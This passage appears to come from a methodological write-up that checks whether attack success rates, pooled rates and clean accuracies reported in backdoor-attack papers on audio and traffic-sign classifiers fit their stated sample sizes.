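
| Trigger | Defence | Reported ASR | Successes out of 900 | Successes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency | None | 99.89% | 899 | Impossible |
| Jitter | None | 98.78% | 889 | Impossible |
| Rate | Pruning | 3.33% | 30 | Impossible |
| Static | Pruning | 99.10% | Impossible | 991 |
| Moving | Pruning | 81.40% | Impossible | 814 |
| Smart | Pruning | 62.30% | Impossible | 623 |

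The table seems to mix two denominators. Miah and colleagues apparently excluded the target class only for their own triggers, not the earlier ones. This makes little difference for rates near 100%, but Smart's 62.30% of all recordings could be anywhere from 58.1% to 69.2% of the recordings outside the target class, depending on how many target-class recordings kept their label.

One percentage that matches a whole-number count out of the assumed number of recordings is only weak evidence that the number is right. With 900 recordings, 901 of the 10,001 possible two-decimal percentages can occur, so a random figure fits about one time in eleven. Above 10,000 inputs, every figure fits. An average over several runs may also not match any whole-number count, even if the assumed number is right. One of Miah and colleagues' experiments with several targets has a clean accuracy of 66.75%, which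 no count out of 1,000 can give, so it either used more recordings or averaged several results.

Wang, Gao and colleagues report more triggered source images for their traffic-sign attacks than any one class contains, and the same check rules out one explanation. If they had spread 2,000 images over six runs and pooled the successes, each ASR would be a multiple of 0.05%, but none of the four is (93.44%, 94.58%, 95.92% and 96.21%). The four figures could still be averages of six separate rates.

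Pooled and separate rates have to agree as well. The pooled rate must lie between the ASR and the FTR, and its position gives the share of source inputs in the count:

Source share = (pooled rate − FTR) / (ASR − FTR)

For the running example, the source share is (15.2 − 5.0)/(97.0 − 5.0) = 11.1%, which matches the expected one class in nine. If a paper reported the same ASR and FTR but a pooled rate of 30%, the source share would be 27%. Either the test set would contain far more source images than the paper's description implies, or one of the three rates would be wrong.

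Overall clean accuracy similarly limits how low the accuracy of any one class can be. With ten equal classes and an overall accuracy of 92.6%, no class can score below 26%, because the other nine can't exceed 100%. If a table lists a source-class accuracy of 20% next to that average, either the table contains an error or the classes are not equal in size.
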